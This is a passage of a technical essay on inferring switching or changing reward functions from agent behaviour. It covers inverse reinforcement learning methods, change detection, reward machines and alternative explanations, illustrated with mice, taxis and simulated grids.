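2. Record a switch at the beginning of that interval, and keep its rewards and values.
3. Repeat from the step before, until the intervals reach the first step.

A reward function that explains an interval also explains every interval inside it, so the algorithm can find each boundary by bisection, halving the range of possible starting points with every test. For 50 steps this takes about six tests per interval, whereas there are 1.9 million ways to place five switches.

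The same property is why no other explanation has fewer switches. The algorithm makes the last interval as long as possible, so no other explanation's last interval can begin earlier. The second-to-last interval can't begin earlier than the algorithm's either, because it would then contain a stretch that no constant reward function can explain, as the algorithm has already found. The same argument applies to each earlier interval, so no other explanation can reach the first step with fewer intervals.

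This argument assumes that the rewards chosen for later intervals can't spoil the fit of earlier ones. They can't, because potential shaping can absorb any change in the values at an interval's end. (The printed proof adjusts the reward only at the interval's last step, which would stop it being constant. Adding the same shaping term at every step repairs the proof.)

Shehab and colleagues offer another way to choose among explanations, which suits objectives that change often. The method assumes every reward function is a weighted sum of a few unknown features. If we write the rewards as a matrix with one column per time step, K features give it a rank of at most K. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, called the nuclear norm, which is a standard convex substitute for rank.

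They tried this on an agent whose interest in home and water drifted. The method recovered the two features more cleanly than the drift model of Ashwood and colleagues, though from far more demonstrations, and the recovered rewards transferred well to two altered grids. However, a low rank limits the variety of objectives but not how often they change. The rewards of an agent that alternates between home and water at every step have the same rank as those of an agent that switches once, so an observer would have to look for switches in the recovered weights.

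### Why the test needed eight million trajectories

Shehab and colleagues tested the backward algorithm by simulating an agent on a five-by-five grid for 50 steps, with five switches at random times. The initial rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. Each switch added a random amount to every reward, up to a limit that rose from 0.1 to 0.4 over the episode. They repeated the test with ten reward functions and scored the intervals with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random labels.

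| Trajectories | Switches found, on average | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The errors are all in one direction because of how the algorithm handles sampling error. Estimated policies never satisfy the equations exactly, so it allows each log-probability a margin. After n visits to a state at a particular step, it assumes that an estimated action probability could be wrong by

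ε = √(ln(2 / (1 − δ)) / 2n)

where δ is the confidence level, set to 0.9999. For an action with estimated probability π̂, the margin on the logarithm is ε / (π̂ − ε).

Suppose the visits are spread evenly over the grid and each action has a probability of about 0.2. Then 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 visits per cell at each step, and a margin of about ±0.14. The mildest switch changes no reward by more than 0.1, so a constant reward function halfway between the old and new ones fits the data from both before and after the switch. Eight million trajectories narrow the margin to ±0.02, which is too small for that function to fit.

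The algorithm also never found more than five switches. As long as the true policies lie within the margins, the true five-switch explanation is still a candidate, and the algorithm will replace it only with one that has fewer switches. The number it finds is therefore best read as a lower bound.

The figure of eight million trajectories is specific to this case, where the method estimates a separate policy for each of 1,250 combinations of state and step and looks for slight changes in them. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, changes twice as large would need roughly a quarter as many. The published margin is also conservative. One based on the normal approximation would be about 30% narrower and could match it with half the data.

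If the switches didn't line up across trajectories, however, each estimated policy would blend different modes, and a boundary found in that blend might not match a switch in any trajectory.

### During the recording or after it

When a single trajectory has its own hidden switch, the observer can try to detect it as it happens or look for it afterwards. The standard names for these two calculations are filtering and smoothing, as used in *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions* (De Castro, Gassiat and Le Corff, 2015). Filtering computes the probability of each mode from the data so far and needs only the forward recursion. Smoothing uses the whole record and adds the backward recursion. A robot that helps a person has to use filtering, but a neuroscientist with a finished recording can use smoothing.

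The walker on the ring follows its preferred direction 80% of the time and switches modes with probability 0.1. After a long run of clockwise moves, filtering gives mode C a probability of 96.4%, which can't go higher because the mode may just have changed. In the middle of such a run, smoothing gives 99.5%, because the later moves make it less likely that the mode had just changed.

Now suppose the walker starts moving anticlockwise. Filtering gives mode A a probability of 37% after one such move, 72% after two and 89% after three. An observer who announces a switch when the probability passes 50% waits for two moves, and one who requires 95% waits for five. The 50% threshold will produce more false alarms, because a walker still in mode C makes two slips in a row 4% of the time.

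Engineers call this problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a Bayesian version in which the change happens only once, with the same probability at each step until it does. A recursion updates the probability that the change has already happened, which is equivalent to filtering for an agent that never returns to its old objective.

### Evidence per step

The speed of detection depends on how differently the agent acts in its two modes. Each move has a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of its probability in mode A minus the logarithm of its probability in mode C. If the walker is in mode A, the average ratio is

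D = Σₐ π(a | A) ln [π(a | A) / π(a | C)] = 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.83

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the log-likelihood ratio averages below zero before a change and above zero after it, and that the divergence controls the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms.

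The walker is nine times as likely to keep its mode as to change it, so the evidence for a switch must overcome a prior penalty of ln 9, or 2.2 nats. At 0.83 nats per step, this takes on average 2.2 / 0.83 = 2.6 steps in the new mode, or roughly three. Two anticlockwise moves in a row are enough, but the walker doesn't always make them.

A short visit to another mode is harder to detect because it needs two switches, with a total penalty of 4.4 nats. Suppose three anticlockwise moves interrupt a long clockwise run. They provide 3 ln 4 = 4.2 nats of evidence for mode A, which is less than the penalty, so the most likely segmentation classifies them as slips. Four moves provide 5.5 nats, which is enough to classify them as a visit to mode A. On the ring, 27% of segments last three steps or fewer, so the most likely segmentation tends to contain too few switches even when the observer knows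 the true policies and switching law. The mode probabilities are more sensitive to short visits because they sum over many possible mode sequences. Smoothing gives mode A a probability of 63% at the middle of the three moves.

Detecting a switch is also easier than finding the exact step where it happened. Suppose an observer knows both policies and that a long recording contains exactly one switch, from C to A. Placing the boundary too late assigns some of mode A's moves to mode C. Each anticlockwise move among them lowers the log-likelihood by ln 4, and each clockwise slip raises it by ln 4. The true boundary is the single best fit only if the slips, counted outwards from the switch, are always fewer than the other moves. This has a probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 / 0.8) = 0.6 in each direction, so it holds in both directions only 36% of the time, and otherwise another step fits at least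 as well.

The table repeats these calculations for walkers that are more or less consistent:

| Moves in the preferred direction | Evidence per step (nats) | Steps to outweigh ln 9 | True switch step is the single best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 27 | 4% |
| 70% | 0.34 | 6.5 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.83 | 2.6 | 36% |
| 90% | 1.76 | 1.2 | 64% |

If a walker switches every ten steps on average and takes its preferred direction only 60% of the time, it usually switches again before an observer has enough evidence to detect the previous switch. With unlimited data, the observer could still learn the walker's two policies and its switching law, but couldn't track most of its mode changes.

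A longer recording does little to pin down the switch, because moves far from it provide almost no information about its exact position. Economists have found the same limit for abrupt changes in regression models, which they call structural breaks. Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that when a record and its segments grow longer together, the estimated position of a break converges to the true one as a fraction of the record, but the estimated date doesn't converge to the true date.

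More trajectories help if they all switch at the same step, because their evidence adds up. With ten walkers, moving the boundary one step away from the true switch lowers the log-likelihood by 8.3 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 4,000 to 1. *Estimation of the time of change in panel data* (2015) makes the same argument for many time series with a common change. Ten trajectories can therefore be enough if the policies are known and very different. Shehab and colleagues needed millions because their policies were unknown and changed only slightly.

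### Moves that reveal nothing

Evidence per step also varies by state. In states where both modes have the same action probabilities, D is zero and the agent's moves contain no evidence about its mode. For example, a mouse at a dead end in the labyrinth has to turn back whether it wants water or to go home.

Suppose an agent is clearly in mode C when it enters a stretch of five such steps and in mode A when it leaves. If the switching probability is the same everywhere, the switch is about equally likely to have happened at any of six points, so the best guess will be right about one time in six. A million similar trajectories would not improve the guess for this one because, as in the two-cell corridor, we can't learn from them where in the stretch switches are more common.

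De Castro and colleagues fit a hidden Markov model to one part of a recording and use it to compute mode probabilities in another. They prove that as the fitted parameters approach the true ones, these probabilities approach those the true model would give. So if the true model gives two modes 50% each, more data will bring the estimate closer to 50%, not to certainty. They also show that the effect of an error at one step fades geometrically with distance, so errors at distant steps matter little.

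Their theorem covers ordinary hidden Markov models in which any mode can follow any other. It therefore excludes models in which the observed state affects the actions, or in which an animal always goes home after drinking. But in those models too, improving the model is different from locating a switch more precisely. Adding places where the objectives lead to different actions, such as a junction with water on one side and home on the other, would help locate switches more than recording more animals in the same corridors.

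### How people judge a change of goal

People make similar inferences when they watch someone turn round in the street. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared such judgments with filtering and smoothing. Participants watched a dot representing an alien move through simple mazes, each with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap.

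In one experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that paused partway, and rated how likely each goal was at that moment. In another, 16 people saw the alien's whole path and rated which goal it had at an earlier point, for 95 combinations of path and point. The first task corresponds to filtering and the second to smoothing.

Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models. Three assume a softmax policy that favours short routes, with either one fixed goal, a goal that may change after any move, or a fixed goal with a possible subgoal on the way. The fourth considers only the latest move. The table shows the correlation of each model with people's ratings:

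| Model | Present goal, from the path so far | Earlier goal, from the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal, possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best in both tasks. The two fixed-goal models did badly in the second task because they must give the same answer for every point on a path, whereas people's answers varied.

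The small lead over the latest-move model comes mostly from paths on which the latest moves were uninformative. On one of these paths, the alien walked round the wall although a gap offered a shorter way to goal B. When it then made a move that suited A and B equally, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They were evidently using the earlier detour, which the latest-move model does not use. When the alien next turned towards B, people changed their minds at once. The changing-goal model's ratings shifted at once too, while the fixed-goal model's still favoured A. In the mazes without a gap, the same detour was not evidence against B, because there was no shorter way.

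People did not behave exactly like one ideal observer, though. The best-fitting probability of a goal change was 0.25 per move when they judged present goals and 0.65 when they judged past goals, although the paths were much the same. They were also less certain about past goals, whereas an ideal observer is on average more certain when smoothing than when filtering. Baker and colleagues suggest that the retrospective task was harder and that its instructions made the aliens seem more erratic by saying that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go.

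In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted its next one. When paths from different starting points all bent through the same spot, people expected the alien to go there again. The subgoal model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the changing-goal model. A turn that looks like a change of goal in one path can look like part of a fixed plan when it recurs across several. The experimenters drew the paths and the aliens had no goals, so all three experiments test how people interpret movement, not whether their interpretations are correct.

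### Tracking a reward that jumps

An observer may also have to learn the reward functions while they are changing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) analyses an observer who watches another learner, such as a radar still adjusting its settings. The observer sees each setting the radar tries and a noisy gradient, which estimates how the reward would change if the setting moved slightly.

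The observer's algorithm moves through the possible settings using these gradients and some added noise, and it spends exponentially more time where the reward is higher. The logarithm of the time it spends at each setting therefore estimates the reward function. The algorithm's step size μ stays constant, so it keeps responding to new data.

Krishnamurthy lets the reward function jump between several versions according to a Markov chain that the observer doesn't know. The probability of a jump at each step is proportional to a small number η. As both μ and η become small, the result depends on their relative size:

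- If η is much smaller than μ, jumps are so rare that the algorithm behaves as though there were one reward function.
- If they are comparable, the algorithm's movements follow the jumps.
- If η is much larger than μ, the algorithm recovers only the average of the reward functions, weighted by how often each is in force.

The last case resembles fitting one reward function to the walker on the ring, where the preferences for the two directions cancel out. A larger step size would let the observer respond sooner, but the theorem describes the limit of very small steps and doesn't give how many observations a particular accuracy requires. Even in the middle case, the reward estimate depends on where the algorithm has spent its time, so a segment has to last long enough for the algorithm to explore the new reward function. The observer also has an advantage here, because a gradient shows directly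 which way the reward increases, whereas someone watching a mouse or a taxi sees only what it does.

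## Can a switching objective be told apart from a fixed one?

An observer must infer a change of objective from an agent acting differently in the same recorded state at different times. But an agent with a single fixed objective can also act this way. It may be responding to something the recording leaves out, working through a task with several stages, making systematic mistakes, or still learning. A model that has no objectives and just copies the behaviour in each mode may predict the data as well as one with switching objectives.

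### Something the observer left out

The simplest alternative to a switching objective is a single reward function with better features. One of Nguyen's reviewers had this in mind when asking why taxi speed wasn't part of the reward. Even if drivers can't plan with speeds they haven't seen yet, the observer can add the current speed to the recorded state. A driver with one fixed reward function over roads and speeds could then take the detour in slow traffic and the direct route otherwise.

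The two accounts differ in whether a driver's earlier speed helps predict the next choice. Suppose two drivers are on the same road at the same speed, but one has crawled the whole way and the other was moving fast a minute ago. If the reward is fixed and depends only on road and speed, they should choose alike. In Nguyen's model, the first is probably still in the "detour" mode and the second has probably left it, so they may choose differently. Fifty-nine trips are too few to make that comparison road by road.

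Another reviewer's main complaint was that states in the simulated grids had too few features for any single reward function to fit well, which could explain why the rival algorithm did poorly and didn't improve with more data. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that extra features sometimes make a single reward function sufficient, but answered that they had designed the experiments to study problems where no single one is enough. That is a fair description of the grids, but it means the results only show that the algorithm works when the objective really switches. They don't establish that a switching model would beat a single reward function with enough features on data where we don't know whether the objective switches.

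A reward function that scores every state-action pair separately is a stronger rival because it can reproduce any fixed policy. On the ring, it still can't do better than −0.693 per step, while predicting each of the walker's moves from the previous two can reach −0.638. If earlier moves improve predictions in this way, no fixed policy over the recorded states is adequate.

The observer can't tell from the improvement what is missing, though. A wind that pushes the walker's choices clockwise for ten steps on average and then turns would leave the same record as a change of objective. The observer has to either measure the suspected circumstance, such as the wind, and check whether the past still helps predict the next move, or hold it constant and check whether the apparent switches stop.

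### A task with stages

An agent may also act differently because it has reached a different stage of one task. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a way to write such tasks down, as a finite-state machine that specifies the reward. The machine has a few nodes, which record progress through the task, and a labelling function L that gives each state a label, such as the name of a room. When the agent reaches a new state s′, the machine moves from node u to node u′ and pays a reward:

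u′ = δ(u, L(s′)) and r = ρ(u, L(s′))

For example, a guard has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order and gets a reward of 1 for completing the round. In the same corridor, the guard turns one way when B is next and another when C is next. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that once the node is part of the state, the reward depends only on the present. The guard can therefore plan the whole round as an ordinary decision problem.

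A node serves the same purpose as a mode, but the labels determine the next node, so an observer who knows the machine always knows the current stage. The guard's objective never changes either. Krishnan's list of subgoals, with its flags for regions already reached, is a simple machine of this kind.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, infer a reward machine without seeing its rewards or nodes. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two sequences of labels, those sequences must lead to different nodes. Each pair becomes a logical constraint, and a solver searches for the smallest machine that satisfies them all. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then infers the rewards.

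They prove that the observer never needs histories longer than |S|u² steps, where u is the largest number of nodes allowed. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of a state and two nodes, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. For the guard, with 16 grid cells and up to four nodes, the limit is 256 steps, but in practice histories of six steps were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its nodes.

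However, the stages can't always be recovered from behaviour. In one task, an agent had to stack blocks in two arrangements while avoiding a third. Success led to a node where the reward was always 1, and the forbidden arrangement led to a node where it was always 0. In both nodes the agent's actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved at random, and its later behaviour could not be used to distinguish success from failure. The solver returned a machine with three nodes, although the true machine had four. With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted histories of the same length.

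Shehab and colleagues also fitted a machine to the 200 labyrinth trips by thirsty mice that Ashwood and Zhu had analysed. They labelled the water port, the home state and everywhere else, and allowed at most two nodes. This produced only one machine, which they interpret as a mouse that first seeks water and then explores or goes home. The same trips now have three published descriptions: drifting weights, random jumps between two modes, and one fixed task with two stages. The last is a serious alternative to the other two, since drinking is an obvious event that could end a stage. But Shehab and colleagues chose the labels and the limit of two nodes beforehand, so the result doesn't show that a random switch would fit worse.

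More detailed comparisons could tell the two apart. Suppose two mice have drunk and reached the same junction, one directly and the other after wandering into side branches. If drinking alone starts the second stage, both mice are in the same node and should choose alike. If the mode can switch anywhere, the mouse that wandered is more likely to be exploring and should be more likely to keep wandering. An experimenter could also trigger the event early, for example by offering water elsewhere in the maze. If the task is fixed, every mouse should change its behaviour at that moment, whereas if the switch is random, only some should.

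No comparison can rule out a fixed objective with unlimited memory. Let h be everything recorded up to the present, including the current state s. A switching agent's next action then has the probability

π(a | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) π(a | s, z)

A different agent with the single, unchanging reward r(h, a) = ln π(a | h) has value zero after every history, so it acts with exactly the probabilities π(a | h). On the ring, this reward favours keeping the same direction, and does so more strongly the longer a run has lasted. After one clockwise move at the start, the agent moves clockwise again 64.4% of the time. This rises to 70.1% after two such moves and 71.7% after three, and approaches 72.3% as the run continues.

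That agent and the switching walker would produce identical recordings, but a reward machine would need infinitely many nodes to match them exactly, because every extra clockwise move changes the probabilities slightly. Two modes and one switching probability are a much simpler description. For the guard, the reward machine is the simpler description, because a random switch would have to coincide with entering the right room every time.

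When several machines fit the observed behaviour, the observer can choose what to look at next. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) look for two histories that end in the same state but divide the candidate machines, with about half sending both histories to the same node and the rest sending them to different nodes. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, this rules out the half that send both to the same node. In a simulated warehouse, where the labels were also unknown, more than 150,000 candidates fitted histories of three steps. Starting from a sample of 10,000, the method found the true machine in all 15 trials by the time histories reached 12 steps, while randomly chosen pairs produced no useful constraint even at 20 steps. The method assumes that the observer can look up the agent's exact policy after any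 history, which is realistic for a simulated robot but not for a mouse.

### Copying the behaviour in each mode

The autoregressive hidden Markov model copies the behaviour in each mode without modelling what the animal wants. Ke and colleagues compared it with SWIRL on the mice wandering in an empty arena. All four versions of SWIRL had higher held-out scores than both this model and a variant of it whose switches depend on the state. This seems to favour models that learn rewards, and Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour.

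The mathematics doesn't support that conclusion. An unrestricted reward function can reproduce any softmax policy, so the best likelihood it can reach is the same as for copying the behaviour.

Suppose we give the copying model the policies and switching probabilities from the simplest version of SWIRL, which has a plain chain and no history. In the arena data, where each action is the next type of behaviour, the copying model then gives every trajectory exactly the same probability as SWIRL does. Its lower published score must therefore come from how Ke and colleagues fitted it, perhaps from the starting values or the treatment of rare transitions. Fitting through rewards may give stable estimates from limited data, but that would be a statistical advantage, not evidence that mice pursue rewards. A simple check on the fitting would be to start the copying model from SWIRL's solution and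 continue from there.

Likelihood can favour rewards over copying only if something restricts the rewards, and a restriction that seems strict may have no effect. Suppose rewards in the labyrinth depend only on the mouse's location, and every recorded step takes the mouse to a neighbouring node. A policy then assigns probabilities to 252 possible moves from 127 nodes, which leaves 125 free numbers because the probabilities at each node add up to 1. A location-based reward function can reproduce any such policy, because the policy at a junction fixes the differences in value between that junction's neighbours, and these differences can never contradict one another in a maze without loops. They can contradict one another on the ring, which is a loop.

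The restriction would be testable if the maze had loops, or if pauses counted as actions, as in the shorter labyrinth trips. A tighter restriction, such as allowing rewards at only three places, would also be testable. If such a model predicted new trips as well as unrestricted copying did, that would count somewhat in its favour, because it would need far fewer parameters.

### Reusing the rewards in altered surroundings

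A learned reward should have its clearest advantage over a copied policy when the surroundings change, because the copied policy can't adapt. One of Nguyen's reviewers asked for a similar test, which would score the value of the resulting behaviour instead of the likelihood. Nguyen and colleagues replied that this requires the true reward functions, which real datasets often lack. That is true of the taxi data, but they knew the true reward functions in their simulated grids.

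Shehab and colleagues tested transfer with a simulated agent whose interest in home and water drifted over 50 steps. They gave several methods the agent's exact policy on an open five-by-five grid, then reused the inferred rewards on two altered grids. One had barriers, and the other had sticky cells where any action left the agent in place with probability 0.8. The scores are log-likelihoods of new trajectories from an agent with the true rewards. Choosing among the five actions at random would score about −1.609.

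| Source of the predictions | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank rewards (Shehab) | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Drifting rewards (Ashwood) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward function | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank rewards closed 94% of the gap between copying and the true rewards on the first grid, and 73% on the second. But both gaps are small. Even on the sticky grid, the inferred rewards make a typical action only about 6% more probable than copying does.

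Inferring rewards does not guarantee better transfer than copying. The single fixed reward function did worse than copying on both grids, even though that method received the true features, and the drift model did worse on the grid with barriers. The reward function r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) fits the original data perfectly but can never transfer better than copying. It makes the value of every state zero whatever the dynamics, so the agent's predicted policy is its old one in any new surroundings. Transfer therefore depends on which reward function a method selects from those that fit the data equally well, and Shehab's method selected one that transferred well in this case.

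The test used rewards that drifted, an exact policy instead of recordings, and an agent that knew its future rewards, so it doesn't show how well the rewards from Zhu's or Ke's models would transfer. An equivalent experiment in mice would fit all the rival models in one maze, close a passage, and predict the new routes without refitting. The existing labyrinth recordings can't be used for this because the maze never changed.

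### Mistakes that look like new goals

Suppose the walker on the ring always wants to go clockwise but has confused spells in which it moves counterclockwise four times as often as clockwise. Its moves would have the same probabilities as before, with the confused spells in place of mode A. The observer would report two objectives, although the walker has one objective and an intermittent fault.

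Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. In their model, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π, and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always outputting the same policy. Their paper isn't about switching, but it implies that a recording with K modes could come from one planner and K reward functions, or from K planners and one reward function. Unless we assume something about the planner, we can always explain the recording with a single objective.

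A preference for simple explanations might seem to help, as it did with the reward machines. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program also yields the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this limit:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere
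- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does

Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. A mouse that wants water and plans well is about as simple to describe as one that hates water and plans to get what it hates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. Unlike the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, this one may remain even if we observe the agent in many environments.

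This result applies to observers who assume almost nothing, whereas inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a great deal. A softmax policy, for example, assumes that the planner's slips are independent and that worse ones are rarer. In practice, real biases repeat, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated poor choices mislead methods that expect random slips. A switching model can assign the repeated choices their own mode, as it does with four wrong moves in a row on the ring. It could likewise assign a separate reward function to a habit of overshooting one turning.

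To separate goals from faults, a researcher needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which can't be inferred from behaviour. A modest example is that drinking reduces the desire for water but doesn't affect the ability to plan. If so, giving a mouse water beforehand should make a real "water" mode rarer but leave a habit unchanged.

Rosenberg's comparison of two groups of mice comes close to this experiment, and the results fit. The models found an objective centred on the port in the thirsty mice but not in the others. But the mice that weren't thirsty also got no water from the port, so they had never learned it was worth visiting. A cleaner test would let the same mice learn where the water is and then vary their thirst from night to night.

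### One goal, still being learned

That difference between the groups points to the last alternative, in which the agent's reward stays fixed while its knowledge changes. In 2019, Jacq and colleagues proposed a setting called learning from a learner, in which an observer watches an agent improve. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) defines it, the observer sees a series of policies and looks for one reward function that explains each step from one policy to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) works from the agent's states and actions alone, but assumes that the agent adjusts its policy parameters θ by the rule

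θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ∇J(θₜ)

Here J is the expected total reward under the current policy, and the observer knows the learning rate α, which is small.

A switching model fitted to an agent that is still learning a fixed task could describe its clumsy early behaviour and its skilled later behaviour as two objectives. The order of events helps to distinguish learning from switching. If the agent follows the exact gradient of its objective J in small steps, every change of policy raises J, so the agent can never return to a policy it has left. An agent that alternates between the same two policies many times therefore can't be improving at one fixed task in a fixed environment. Noisy updates may undo a small step, but they don't explain regular returns well. By this standard, the sudden improvement of some mice in the labyrinth looks like learning, whereas repeated cycles of drinking, exploring and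 going home do not.

Real learners may not follow a gradient, and an observer can infer less under weaker assumptions about how they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of learner: one whose average shortfall relative to the best fixed policy shrinks to zero, and one that gradually approaches the optimal softmax policy. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Both assumptions concern the long run, so an observer can't use them alone to determine whether one odd stretch early in a recording reflects a different goal or a poor attempt at the same one.

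Learning can also produce repeated returns to earlier behaviour if the world keeps changing. Suppose a thirsty mouse is 95% sure that the left spout is the good one. The good spout gives water on 75% of visits and the other never does. The mouse's confidence should fall to 83% after one dry visit to the left spout, 54% after two and 23% after three. A mouse that picks the likelier spout would stay after the first two dry visits and abruptly change sides after the third, although it wanted water throughout. When the experimenters swap the spouts back, the old behaviour will return.

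The observer can test this explanation on Zhu's mice by computing what a well-informed mouse would believe on each trial and adding that belief to the state. If the modes then no longer improve predictions, they were standing in for beliefs. If switches still occur when the mouse has had no new evidence, a change of objective becomes more plausible.
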